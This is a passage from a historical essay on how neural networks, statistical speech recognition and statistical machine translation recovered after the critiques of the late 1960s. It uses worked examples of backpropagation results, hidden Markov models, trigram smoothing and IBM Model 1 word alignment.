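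Werbos believes the idea reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Werbos's evidence is thin, since it consists mostly of his own recollections, including a conversation with a stranger at a party. LeCun and David Parker appear to have developed similar methods independently, which makes it quite plausible that Rumelhart's group did too.

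Minsky called the idea "certainly trivial", and Papert told Olazaran that everybody had known about this kind of step-by-step improvement for years. This is hard to reconcile with the failures of the 1960s. Papert also pointed out that the 1986 experiments were so small that anyone could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. If so, the first step did not depend on faster computers.

### What the 1986 experiments showed

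The letter by Rumelhart and colleagues in *Nature* describes two main experiments. In the first, a network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of on-off inputs was symmetrical about its center. Minsky and Papert had proved that this task needs a hidden layer between input and output. The network learned it after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns.

In each of the network's hidden units, mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern canceled out to zero. The sizes on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives every combination of three inputs a different total. For example, if the 1 and 4 positions on the left are on, they contribute 5, and only their mirror image on the right can contribute −5. Any asymmetrical pattern left a remainder that switched on one of the hidden units, which then turned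 off the output.

The second experiment used two family trees with the same structure, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italian people. The network took a person and a relationship as input, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to output the relatives who fit. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another tracked generations, and a third tracked branches of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

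Four test questions are too few to show how well the network would generalize. The hidden units are stronger evidence because, unlike Rosenblatt's association units, they had learned useful features that nobody had given them. The field had lacked this ability since the early 1960s.

Rumelhart and his colleagues admitted that backpropagation was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Stephen Grossberg made the same objection more forcefully, pointing out that the backward pass needs a copy of weights that are stored elsewhere in the network. Rosenblatt had insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, so backpropagation did more to revive his machine than to support his theory.

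### Minsky and Papert's objections in 1988

Neural network research revived quickly. Olazaran cites a study that found the number of researchers in the field grew from about 200 to 1,200 in the late 1980s. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pair's pessimism had been "misplaced". Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*.

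Minsky and Papert first objected that backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's convergence theorem. It changes the network in small steps that reduce the error, so it can get stuck where no small step helps, even if a better solution exists elsewhere. In that narrow sense, they wrote, backpropagation was less powerful than Rosenblatt's method. They called it "technically wrong" to state, as the 1986 chapter had, that backpropagation leads to solutions in virtually every case.

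They were right about the wording, because a set of small simulations cannot support such a broad statement. But the *Nature* letter contained a good reply. It reported bad hollows only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more opened paths around the barriers. Later theory supported this reply. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this kind of downhill training brings a network with one very wide hidden layer to zero error on the training examples. The proof requires far more hidden units than people use in practice, so it explains only part of the success.

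The objection about scale was more serious. Minsky and Papert feared that the method worked on toy problems but would deteriorate on larger ones, as similar methods had. They pointed to a network that learned parity with four inputs. There were only 16 possible patterns, but the network needed to see each one 2,825 times, or 45,200 presentations in all. They said nobody could tell whether this result was good or bad without knowing why it took so long.

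Parity is an unusually hard test because changing any single input reverses the answer, whereas in most practical tasks similar inputs tend to have similar answers. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, was a better guide to such tasks. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and about 18,000 weights. It took seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. After 50,000 training cycles, or about 12 hours on a VAX computer, it was 95 percent accurate on its 1,024 training words and 78 percent accurate on new text from the same speaker.

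DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, was still better. Neural network researchers were nevertheless impressed, because NETtalk had taken a summer to build and DECtalk about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, replied that the comparable part of DECtalk had taken only three years. NETtalk still showed that backpropagation could handle a much larger problem than four-input parity, but it didn't show that backpropagation was the best way to solve it.

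Plaut and Hinton trained networks to pick out speech-like patterns in noise and to detect edges. They found that the speed of learning depended strongly on the shape of the error surface, which describes how a network's error changes with its weights. This partly supported Minsky and Papert, who had written that researchers would need to know much more about these surfaces for each kind of problem.

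Minsky and Papert also claimed, too strongly, that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognizing whether a figure is connected. A network can mark one black point, use each further layer to mark the black neighbors of the points already marked, and finally check whether any black point remains unmarked. This may take a great many layers, however, and training may not find suitable weights even though they exist. In 1989 George Cybenko and others gave the main theoretical reply of the time, proving that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. Their proofs did not show how many units a practical task would need or, again, whether backpropagation would find the weights.

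Minsky conceded to Olazaran that standards had changed. He said that a method was considered efficient in the 1960s if it needed a few thousand trials, but by 1989 a million was "not so bad". He still doubted that the new networks could solve anything difficult.

### The second dismissal

Léon Bottou, who worked on neural networks at Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, wrote in his *Foreword* (2017) to a reissue of *Perceptrons* that neural network research "died again" after this revival and came back two decades later as deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. Many researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, did turn to other methods. But "died" is an exaggeration, since in 1998 LeCun, Bottou and two colleagues reported that their networks were reading several million bank checks a day.

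The best known of these was the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Laboratories introduced in its modern form in 1992. Like a perceptron, it separates two classes with a weighted sum. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and while Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first one it finds, a support vector machine chooses the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A mathematical shortcut called the kernel lets it use a huge number of fixed combinations of the inputs without calculating each one. If those combinations include the product of the two inputs, the machine can easily learn exclusive-or.

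The error surface of a support vector machine is a single bowl, so training always reaches the best solution. Vapnik's theory also put limits on the expected error on new examples. Minsky and Papert had found both of these missing in backpropagation. Researchers also had good reason to prefer support vector machines because they did well on the modest collections of data that most researchers had and took less trial and error to set up.

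The worked example above shows why networks with many layers were often very hard to train. The hidden unit's share of the error was multiplied by a slope of 0.25, the largest slope a smooth unit of that kind can have. If the connecting weights are about 1, ten such steps shrink the error signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in a 1991 thesis in Munich.

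In March 1995 at Bell Laboratories, Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, who led the department, a fancy dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel in turn bet that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks work as well as they do. The bets were put in writing, with LeCun as witness, and Vapnik and Jackel each lost the one he had proposed. Vapnik had good theoretical reasons to prefer his own method, but they did not justify such a confident forecast about what everyone else would use.

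Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft wrote in 2003 that neural networks had fallen out of favor over the previous five years. They reported that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference that began with a focus on neural networks, had said that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that mentioned support vector machines did better. This does not prove that reviewers were prejudiced, because a once-fashionable subject may have attracted many weak papers. But in the same article, the three reported that a neural network had achieved an error rate of 0.4 percent on a standard set of handwritten digits, the best result known at the time.

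Other evidence is anecdotal. Participants have often said that NIPS rejected a proposed workshop on deep learning in 2007, so the organizers held their own meeting nearby and drew a large crowd. The story comes from people whose approach later succeeded, and conferences reject workshops for many reasons.

### ImageNet in 2012

The turning point was a contest to classify photographs. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled pictures, and from 2010 researchers competed on a part of it with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and made an error if none was right. The winners' error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011.

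In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with neural networks and got an error rate of 15.3 percent. The next best team got 26.2 percent. The Toronto team had combined several networks, some of which had also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest. Using only the contest's data, the team got 16.4 percent, still almost ten percentage points ahead.

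The network had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each unit processed a small patch of the layer's input and units for different patches shared the same weights. Learning to recognize a shape on the left therefore helped the network do so on the right. Rosenblatt's simplest perceptrons had lacked this ability. LeCun had used convolutional layers to recognize handwritten digits in 1989.

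Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. The network went through the images about 90 times, for a total of more than 100 million presentations. This was very inefficient by the standard Minsky remembered from the 1960s, a few thousand trials, but on the hardware of 2012 it took only five to six days.

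Several training techniques also helped:

- Most units output zero for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one. The slope is then 1 whenever the unit is active, so the blame does not shrink by at least three quarters at every layer. In a test on smaller pictures, a network of such units learned about six times as fast as one with S-shaped units.
- The program trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture, which gave it more variety than the original collection.
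- In two of the last layers, it switched off a random half of the units at each step. This technique, known as dropout, kept units from relying too heavily on one another and made the network less likely to memorize its training pictures.

The learning method was still backpropagation with momentum. Removing any single middle layer made the results noticeably worse, which suggests that depth mattered as well as size. The contest was a fair test because the organizers had chosen the pictures and the scoring rule, and competitors could not see the answers. The result was hard to dismiss as success on a toy problem, and within a year or two most leading entries used deep networks. In 2015 the winning entry, from Microsoft, used networks of up to 152 layers and had an error rate of 3.6 percent.

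By the end of 2026, very large neural networks trained with backpropagation were writing software, conversing and doing research mathematics. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) notes that he found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean works by explicit logical rules, in the tradition that Minsky and Papert preferred, so both that tradition and neural networks contributed to the result.

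### Scoring the 1969 verdict

The verdict was right about the near term. Minsky and Papert set no date, but they saw no good way to train several layers, and researchers had no widely used method until 17 years after their book. Werbos had a workable one within about five years, but almost nobody knew of it. Neural networks won the ImageNet contest 43 years after the book.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems about one layer with limited tests still hold, and the networks that succeeded do not contradict them. But their judgment that adding layers would be "sterile" was wrong. That judgment was about layered machines in general, and the successful networks still add up weighted evidence in layers, as Rosenblatt's machine did. The smooth units used in backpropagation are therefore a weak reason to call it a new method and say that the old one failed.

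Minsky and Papert were nearly right about their reason for doubting multilayer networks, since no guarantee as general as the one-layer learning theorem carried over to many layers. But they wrongly assumed that a method without such a guarantee would not be worth much, though they offered their judgment only as an intuition.

Readers, not Minsky and Papert, claimed that machine intelligence was out of reach, and this was the most mistaken of the three claims. They took the book as proof that neural networks could never amount to anything. Papert wrote in 1988 that it had really demonstrated "something much less than this". He also called the book misleading for suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were central to the whole approach, so the readers were not the only ones at fault.

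## How speech recognition recovered

Speech recognition recovered slightly earlier than neural networks, and by a different route. A group at IBM treated speech as a signal and had a computer guess the most probable message behind it. By the time backpropagation became widely known in 1986, the group had a working dictation system with a 5,000-word vocabulary.

IBM began this research in 1972. Jelinek recalls that the company feared customers would soon have computers powerful enough for every purpose and stop buying better ones, and somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing. Jelinek came for a summer job and was soon running the group. Only four of its early members knew anything about speech. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines.

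### The noisy channel

In the IBM group's model, the speaker has a string of words *W* in mind, and speaking sends it through a noisy channel. The recognizer receives only the acoustic evidence *A*. At IBM this was a string of symbols, one for each hundredth of a second, drawn from a set of 200 typical sounds. The recognizer should choose the *W* with the highest *P*(*W*|*A*), the probability of the words given the sound.

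Nobody can estimate that probability directly for every possible sound, but Bayes' rule breaks it into manageable parts:

*P*(*W*|*A*) = *P*(*A*|*W*) × *P*(*W*) / *P*(*A*)

The sound has already arrived, so *P*(*A*) is the same for every candidate and cannot affect which one wins. The recognizer therefore looks for the *W* that maximizes

*P*(*A*|*W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor is the probability of this sound if the person said those words, and the IBM group named the part that estimates it the acoustic model. The language model estimates the second factor, the probability that anyone would say those words.

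Suppose someone in a hotel asks for "an ice bucket", which sounds almost exactly like "a nice bucket". With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ice bucket | 0.004 | 0.000012 | 0.000000048 |
| a nice bucket | 0.006 | 0.000002 | 0.000000012 |

"A nice bucket" fits the sound better, but people say "an ice bucket" six times as often, so the product of fit and frequency is four times as large for the second phrase. If these are the only candidates, the recognizer gives it a probability of 80 percent.

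Pierce had argued that when sounds are unclear, listeners rely on their sense of what people are likely to say. The formula replaces that sense with a single number, so the computer doesn't need to understand what "ice" means. The formula also lets researchers build one model from recordings and the other from ordinary text.

### Hidden Markov models

The acoustic model has to recognize a word even though people say it at a different speed each time. IBM used hidden Markov models, as James Baker had in Dragon. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of states, and each state produces sounds with certain probabilities. The states are hidden because the recognizer receives only the sounds.

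A toy model of the word "see" has one state for the *s* and one for the *ee*. At each time step, the *s* state produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a tone with probability 0.1. The *ee* state produces a hiss with probability 0.2 and a tone with probability 0.8. After each step, the model stays in the same state or moves on, with probability 0.5 each.

Suppose the microphone picks up a hiss, a hiss and a tone. There are two ways "see" could have produced them:

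- The *s* lasted two steps and the *ee* one. The probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 for the sounds, times 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 for the moves, or 0.081.
- The *s* lasted one step and the *ee* two. The probability is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.018.

The total, 0.099, is *P*(*A*|*W*) for the word "see". If the speaker is slower, the model stays in each state for longer. To save time, IBM's program followed only the best path for each candidate, although Jelinek acknowledges that this does not always find the most probable sentence.

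A computer can learn all these probabilities from recordings. It starts with rough values, works out which states probably produced which sounds, adjusts the values to match, and repeats. Harpy's builders had instead written rules by hand for how sounds change where words meet. IBM gave each sound a separate model for every possible pair of neighbors, because neighboring sounds blur together. With about 50 sounds, that made 125,000 models, far too many to train, so a program grouped similar contexts.

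### Three-word models and perplexity

IBM's first task used an artificial grammar, which generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The group had written the grammar, so it knew the exact probability of each sentence, *P*(*W*). In about 1978 the group moved to sentences from real office correspondence and had to estimate *P*(*W*). Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, told the others not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke.

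The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. This is a three-word or trigram model:

*P*(*W*) ≈ *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>3</sub>|*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>4</sub>|*w*<sub>2</sub>, *w*<sub>3</sub>) × …

The estimates come from counting. If "thank you" appears 100 times in the training text and "for" follows it 60 times, the probability of "for" after "thank you" is 0.6.

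Simple counting gives a probability of zero to any three-word sequence that is not in the training text. If a speaker uses such a sequence, the whole sentence also gets a probability of zero, and the recognizer is certain to make a mistake. Smoothing fixes this by mixing the three-word estimate with estimates from shorter sequences.

Suppose the text never contains "sign the waiver", but "waiver" follows "the" once in 1,000 times and makes up one word in 20,000 overall. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the smoothed probability of "waiver" after "sign the" is

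0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.00005 = 0.000305

This is small, but clear enough speech can now outweigh it.

The resulting dictation system ran in essentially real time by 1984, as the group had promised IBM's management. Users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. The group called it Tangora, after a typist who typed 147 words a minute at a business show in 1923.

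IBM also introduced perplexity, a better measure of how hard a task is than the ARPA groups' average branching factor. If the possible next words have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty in bits is *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, and the perplexity is 2<sup>*H*</sup>. This is the number of equally likely words that would be just as hard to choose among. With three possible words whose probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼, *H* is 1.5 and the perplexity is about 2.8, slightly less than 3 because one word is more likely than the others.

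Jelinek puts the perplexity of IBM's artificial grammar at about 7 and that of the ARPA program's grammar at 2. For a five-word sentence, a perplexity of 7 is equivalent to about 16,800 equally likely possibilities, and a perplexity of 2 to 32. If he is right, the doubts about Harpy's grammar were well founded. But the figure of 2 is uncertain, because he gives it for the naval task, which he wrongly assigned to the 1970s program. When researchers did use that task, their usual grammar had a perplexity of 60.

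### The common task method

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition program at DARPA. He required the research groups to compete on the same task, an arrangement now known as the common task method. Every group gets the same recordings and transcripts for training. The organizers hold back other recordings for the test and announce in advance how they will score it. According to *Authors vs. Speakers*, people who work on speech and language now take this method for granted.

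The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, left out or inserted, divided by the number spoken. If someone says "list all the cruisers" and the machine prints "list old cruisers now", it has substituted "old" for "all", left out "the" and inserted "now". That is three errors for four spoken words, or 75 percent.

Liberman argues that this method answered Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit" and his complaint about the field's experiments. A group cannot impress a sponsor with a carefully chosen demonstration if it must also report its error rate on recordings it has never heard. He says that DARPA at first wanted mainly to reassure skeptics, and that many researchers complained of feeling back in kindergarten. In an abstract published by AAAS (2011), he writes that the method began as an attempt to guard against fraud and turned out to be a very good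 way to share ideas. It made the field easier to enter and produced evidence of steady progress, which kept money coming for decades before there was a hugely popular product.

Liberman is surely right about the experiments, since groups that test systems on the same recordings can compare results directly. It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the method. A summary published by AAAI, an association for artificial intelligence, also credits long-term funding, larger datasets, faster computers and better machine learning. These improved together, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Liberman also has a stake in the question, since he has long directed the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the shared data.

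ARPA's own study group had already asked for shared recordings in 1971, and Jelinek's group had been comparing methods on fixed tests for years, but Wayne made a whole field work this way.

### Error rates from the 1980s to 2026

The program's first widely used test consisted of questions to a naval database, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, read aloud by people whose speech had not been used to train the machine. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports that the best error rate fell from about 20 percent to 3.6 percent in roughly four years. He then compared the best machines with human listeners on several tests.

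| Test | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Naval questions, perplexity 60 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Naval questions, any word equally likely | 17% | 2% (on nonsense sentences) |
| Newspaper sentences with loud car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Business news, good close microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

The human figures are rough, because the 0.1 percent comes from one listener and some of the others from a committee's majority vote. But the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Telephone conversation was difficult partly because people speak less clearly when they are not reading. In one experiment, volunteers talked freely and later read out transcripts of what they had said. The machine got 52.6 percent of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8 percent in the readings.

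Neural networks brought the next large improvement. They first took over one part of the existing system, estimating from a short stretch of sound which hidden Markov state the speaker was in. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that this had cut the error rate on a test of telephone conversations by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. This was a larger step than those of the preceding decades, when, as Liberman had fairly written a year earlier, the technology had become workable through many small improvements "without any major breakthroughs".

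In 2016 another Microsoft team reported that its system had an error rate of 5.8 percent on telephone conversations between strangers, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. IBM researchers then measured 5.1 percent for more careful transcribers, slightly better than Microsoft's system. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's transcribers had an error rate of 6.8 percent, and its system 10.3 percent.

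Most of today's leading recognizers no longer use hidden Markov models. One neural network, the encoder, turns the sound into lists of numbers, and another, the decoder, writes the text. Engineers can train both together with backpropagation. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues compare 86 systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), using recordings that include audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. As of 27 March 2026, the best average error rate for short English recordings was 5.42 percent. The system with that rate transcribed an hour of speech in about seven seconds, 525 times as fast as it was spoken, whereas Harpy had taken 80 times as long as the speech itself.

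Some of the remaining errors are in the transcripts used to score the systems. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied a popular test made from speeches in the European Parliament. About 3 percent of the words in its official transcripts appear to be wrong. For example, the transcripts often leave out a clearly audible opening "Thank you, Mr President".

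A recognizer that faithfully transcribed the audio would rarely make the same mistakes as the test's transcripts. But the six systems with the best scores on this test reproduced 18 to 30 percent of those mistakes, while systems with error rates of 6.5 percent or more reproduced at most 10 percent. When Lebryk and colleagues added a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a recording, several of the top systems largely stopped copying the mistakes, which suggests that they had learned to recognize the sound of the test.

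Only about 3 percent of the words are affected, so copying up to 30 percent of the mistakes lowers a system's error rate by less than one percentage point. That could easily change the ranking of the leading systems, but it cannot explain the fall from 43 percent to around 5. Still, Pierce's complaint that it was hard to tell what a reported accuracy meant now applies in part to the method that was supposed to answer it.

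### Where recognition still fails

Error rates vary widely between kinds of speech, which an average error rate doesn't show. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, one of the leading systems, gets about 1.6 percent of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks but about 10 percent in meetings, where people interrupt one another and sit far from the microphone. Srivastav and colleagues found that the best system for long recordings had an error rate of 7.32 percent.

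Error rates also vary with accent and dialect. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial recognizers from five large American companies on interviews and found an average error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The systems have improved greatly since then, so these figures do not describe current products, but overall averages cannot show whether the gap has closed.

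Impaired speech is even harder to recognize, partly because few recordings of it are available for training. In a 2025 contest that used recordings of more than 500 people with speech disabilities, the best team had an error rate of 8.1 percent, and ten of the 22 teams did not beat a standard recognizer.

Most of the world's languages also have very few transcribed recordings. Meta has released a system that covers more than 1,600 of them, and reported that it got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of those languages. Even one wrong character can spoil a whole word. Wide coverage also reduces accuracy. Srivastav and colleagues measured an error rate of 8.14 percent in English for one version of the system, well above those of the leading systems.

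### Church's objection

Liberman remembers Ken Church as an MIT student in the 1970s who resisted adding probabilities to his grammar. Church quoted one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." In the late 1980s Church helped bring statistical methods into research on language, and he later worried that they had won too easily.

In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Church writes that the statistical revival had mostly "simply ignored" the arguments of Pierce, the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Minsky and Papert. Researchers in the 1990s had a lot of data but little funding, so they chose problems that simple methods could solve. Church thought this was sensible at the time. But the old objections had dropped out of the textbooks, and he feared that students would be unprepared when the easy problems ran out.

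Chomsky's main objection was that some words depend on others far away. In "The letters from the bank were late", the verb agrees with "letters". A three-word model predicts the verb from only the two words before it, "the bank", and so gives "was" a higher probability. Longer sequences help, but a sentence can always put more words between the noun and its verb. Chomsky also showed that no machine with a fixed amount of memory, including any hidden Markov model, can handle clauses nested inside one another without limit. Church notes that people rarely nest them more than two or three deep, and that attempts to handle distant connections usually introduced errors into more sentences than they corrected.

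Chomsky's second argument was wrong. He claimed that any statistical model would assign the same low probability to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and to the same words in reverse, because neither had ever occurred. That is true of models based on raw counts, but smoothed models can assign different probabilities to sentences they were never trained on. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text and found the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable.

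Pierce's deeper complaint was about science. He thought pattern matching was an "artful deception" that would succeed sooner than real understanding and distract people from it. Chomsky made much the same complaint in 2011, when he objected to defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data". Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, agrees that engineering success is not the aim of science, but argues that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. His reply is reasonable, because a model that predicts speech well must have captured some regularities in it, even if nobody can say which.

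Church expected the next generation to return to grammar and logic, but it turned to neural networks, as Church and Liberman acknowledge in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021). These networks have largely overcome two of the objections. A modern decoder can use everything it has written so far, so "letters" can affect a verb many words later. Networks with hidden layers are also not subject to the limits that Minsky and Papert proved for a single layer. In both cases the critics were right about what the old methods could not do, and the field made progress by replacing those methods, though not with the grammars that Chomsky favored.

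The complaint about science has become stronger, because a three-word model is easy to inspect but nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answer. Church and Liberman write that practice is now well ahead of theory.

### Scoring the 1969 letter

Pierce was right about the near term. He called general-purpose recognition "far away", and 27 years later the best systems still got about two in five words wrong in telephone conversations. He was also right that the field's experiments lacked discipline, and DARPA's program succeeded after adopting it.

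On method, Pierce was mostly right that a machine could not recognize ordinary speech just by identifying one sound or word after another. On the naval test, removing the grammar raised the error rate from 3.6 to 17 percent, and every successful system has used information about which words go together. But Pierce underrated how much can be recognized from sounds alone. Lippmann's human listeners got only 2 percent of words wrong in carefully spoken nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where context was almost no help. With snippets of real conversation, listeners missed about 45 percent of the words when the snippets lasted 0.3 seconds, but only 5 percent when they lasted two seconds. People therefore need context mainly for casual speech, and the early machines needed it more because they were poor at distinguishing sounds.

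Pierce's most sweeping claim was that a general phonetic typewriter would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. The claim about knowledge of the language holds up well. Six of the ten best English systems in March 2026 used a large language model as the decoder, so they had learned from huge amounts of text before they learned to transcribe.

General speech recognition does not need intelligence. Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues reported in *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems* at the end of the 1980s that statistical language models worked well for dictation without any understanding by the machine. Pierce might have answered that those systems were not general, since they needed pauses between words or a limited vocabulary. But the tenth-best system in 2026 is a small network made only for transcription. It cannot hold a conversation or answer a question,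 yet its average error rate is 6.05 percent, about 0.6 percentage points higher than the leader's. It learned a great deal about English from its training transcripts, which was enough to transcribe speech this accurately.

Pierce wrote in the same letter that "a science of speech is possible", and he never said the goal was unreachable under all conditions. But he doubted that talking to machines was worth much. Even in 2011, Church thought a skeptic like Pierce would find decades of spending hard to justify, because speech recognition was not yet something almost everyone used almost every day. It is much closer to that now, so Pierce was wrong about how useful the technology would become, although this does not settle whether the 1969 projects deserved their funding.

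## How machine translation recovered

Machine translation recovered after IBM's speech researchers tried their method on it. Jelinek recalls that in the mid-1980s he and his colleague Robert Mercer spent many after-lunch walks looking for other problems the method might solve. They thought of two, translation and the stock market. The group started on translation in 1987, and in 1993 Mercer left for a hedge fund.

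The group treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel, just as it had treated speech. The model pretends that the speaker thought in English and that the thought was then translated into French. To recover the English, the computer looks for the sentence *E* that maximizes

*P*(*F*|*E*) × *P*(*E*)

where *F* is the French sentence. *P*(*E*) comes from a language model, as in dictation. *P*(*F*|*E*) comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely the French is as a translation of that English. The translation model can be fairly crude, because the language model will reject most bad English.

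The group chose French because it is close to English, and translated into English so that its members could judge the results. They also needed a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. The Canadian parliament had one because it keeps Hansard, its record of debates, in both languages. Nobody in the group spoke French, so four of them commuted to a school in Manhattan that promised to teach it in two weeks.

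### Learning a dictionary from two sentence pairs

Hansard shows which sentences belong together but not which words. IBM Model 1, the simplest of five models that the group published in 1993, works out the word translations by itself. It assumes that each French word came from one word of the English sentence, and that every English word is equally likely to be the source. If *t*(*f*|*e*) is the probability that the English word *e* produces the French word *f*, then, apart from a constant,

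*P*(*F*|*E*) = ∏<sub>*f*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *t*(*f*|*e*)

For each French word, the model adds up the probabilities from all the English words, and then it multiplies the sums together.

Suppose the whole parallel corpus consists of two pairs:

- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

The computer starts with no information about what the words mean, so for each English word it gives each of the three French words a probability of 1/3.

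**Round 1.** In the first pair, "la" could have come from "the" or "house". Each has a 1/3 probability of producing "la", so the computer gives each half the credit. The same happens in the second pair, so "the" gets ½ + ½ = 1 for "la". It also gets ½ for "maison" and ½ for "fleur", for a total of 2. The new probability that "the" produces "la" is therefore 1/2 = 0.50. "House" gets ½ for "la" and ½ for "maison", so its new probability for each is also 0.50.

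In round 2, "the" and "house" are still equally likely to translate as "la", so "the" again gets a total credit of 1 for it. For "maison", "the" has a probability of 0.25 and "house" has 0.50, so the computer gives 1/3 of the credit to "the" and 2/3 to "house". It splits the credit for "fleur" the same way. "The" now has a total credit of 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, and its new estimate for "la" is 1 ÷ 5/3 = 0.60.

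| Estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "the" produces "maison" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "house" produces "maison" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With more rounds, the values in the first and last rows approach 1. The computer learns that "la" means "the" without being given the translation, because the two words appear together in both pairs. That leaves "house" as the more likely match for "maison".

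What the computer learns depends heavily on the corpus. Trained on Hansard, the group's early system gave "hear" a 0.99 probability of being translated as "bravo", because members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" That estimate is right for Hansard but would be badly wrong in a general dictionary.

Model 1 also ignores word order, so it gives "maison la" the same probability as "la maison". The later models added probabilities for where an English word moves and how many French words it produces. "Not", for example, usually produces two, "ne" and "pas".

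### A hostile review and a first test

In 1988 the group submitted its first results to Coling, a conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek reproduces part of an anonymous review dated 1 March. The reviewer wrote that Warren Weaver had already recognized the statistical approach in 1949, and that it "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added, "The crude force of computers is not science."

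Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the 1988 conference proceedings include a paper by the group on statistical translation, so the organizers seem to have overruled the reviewer. The reviewer was right that the idea was old. Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, notes that Weaver's proposals drew on wartime code breaking and information theory. But in 1950 nobody had a large parallel corpus that a computer could read, or a computer able to count the words in one, so researchers could not have shown that the method was mistaken, even if they found it unpromising.

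In 1990 the group published a small test in which the system translated 73 French sentences using the 1,000 most common English words in Hansard. About 5 percent of the translations matched the official English exactly, and 48 percent were acceptable. For "Vous avez besoin de toute l'aide disponible", Hansard has "You need all the help you can get", but the system produced "You need of the whole benefits available". The group counted the keystrokes needed to correct the output and estimated that the system saved 60 percent of a translator's work. This estimate was optimistic, because a translator also has to read the output and decide what is wrong with it.

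### The DARPA evaluations

From 1992 to 1994, DARPA tested several translation systems on newspaper articles. For French, the main comparison was between IBM's Candide and Systran, a system of hand-written rules and dictionaries that the US Air Force had used since 1970. Human judges scored each translation from 0 to 1 for fluency (how well it read as English) and for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept).

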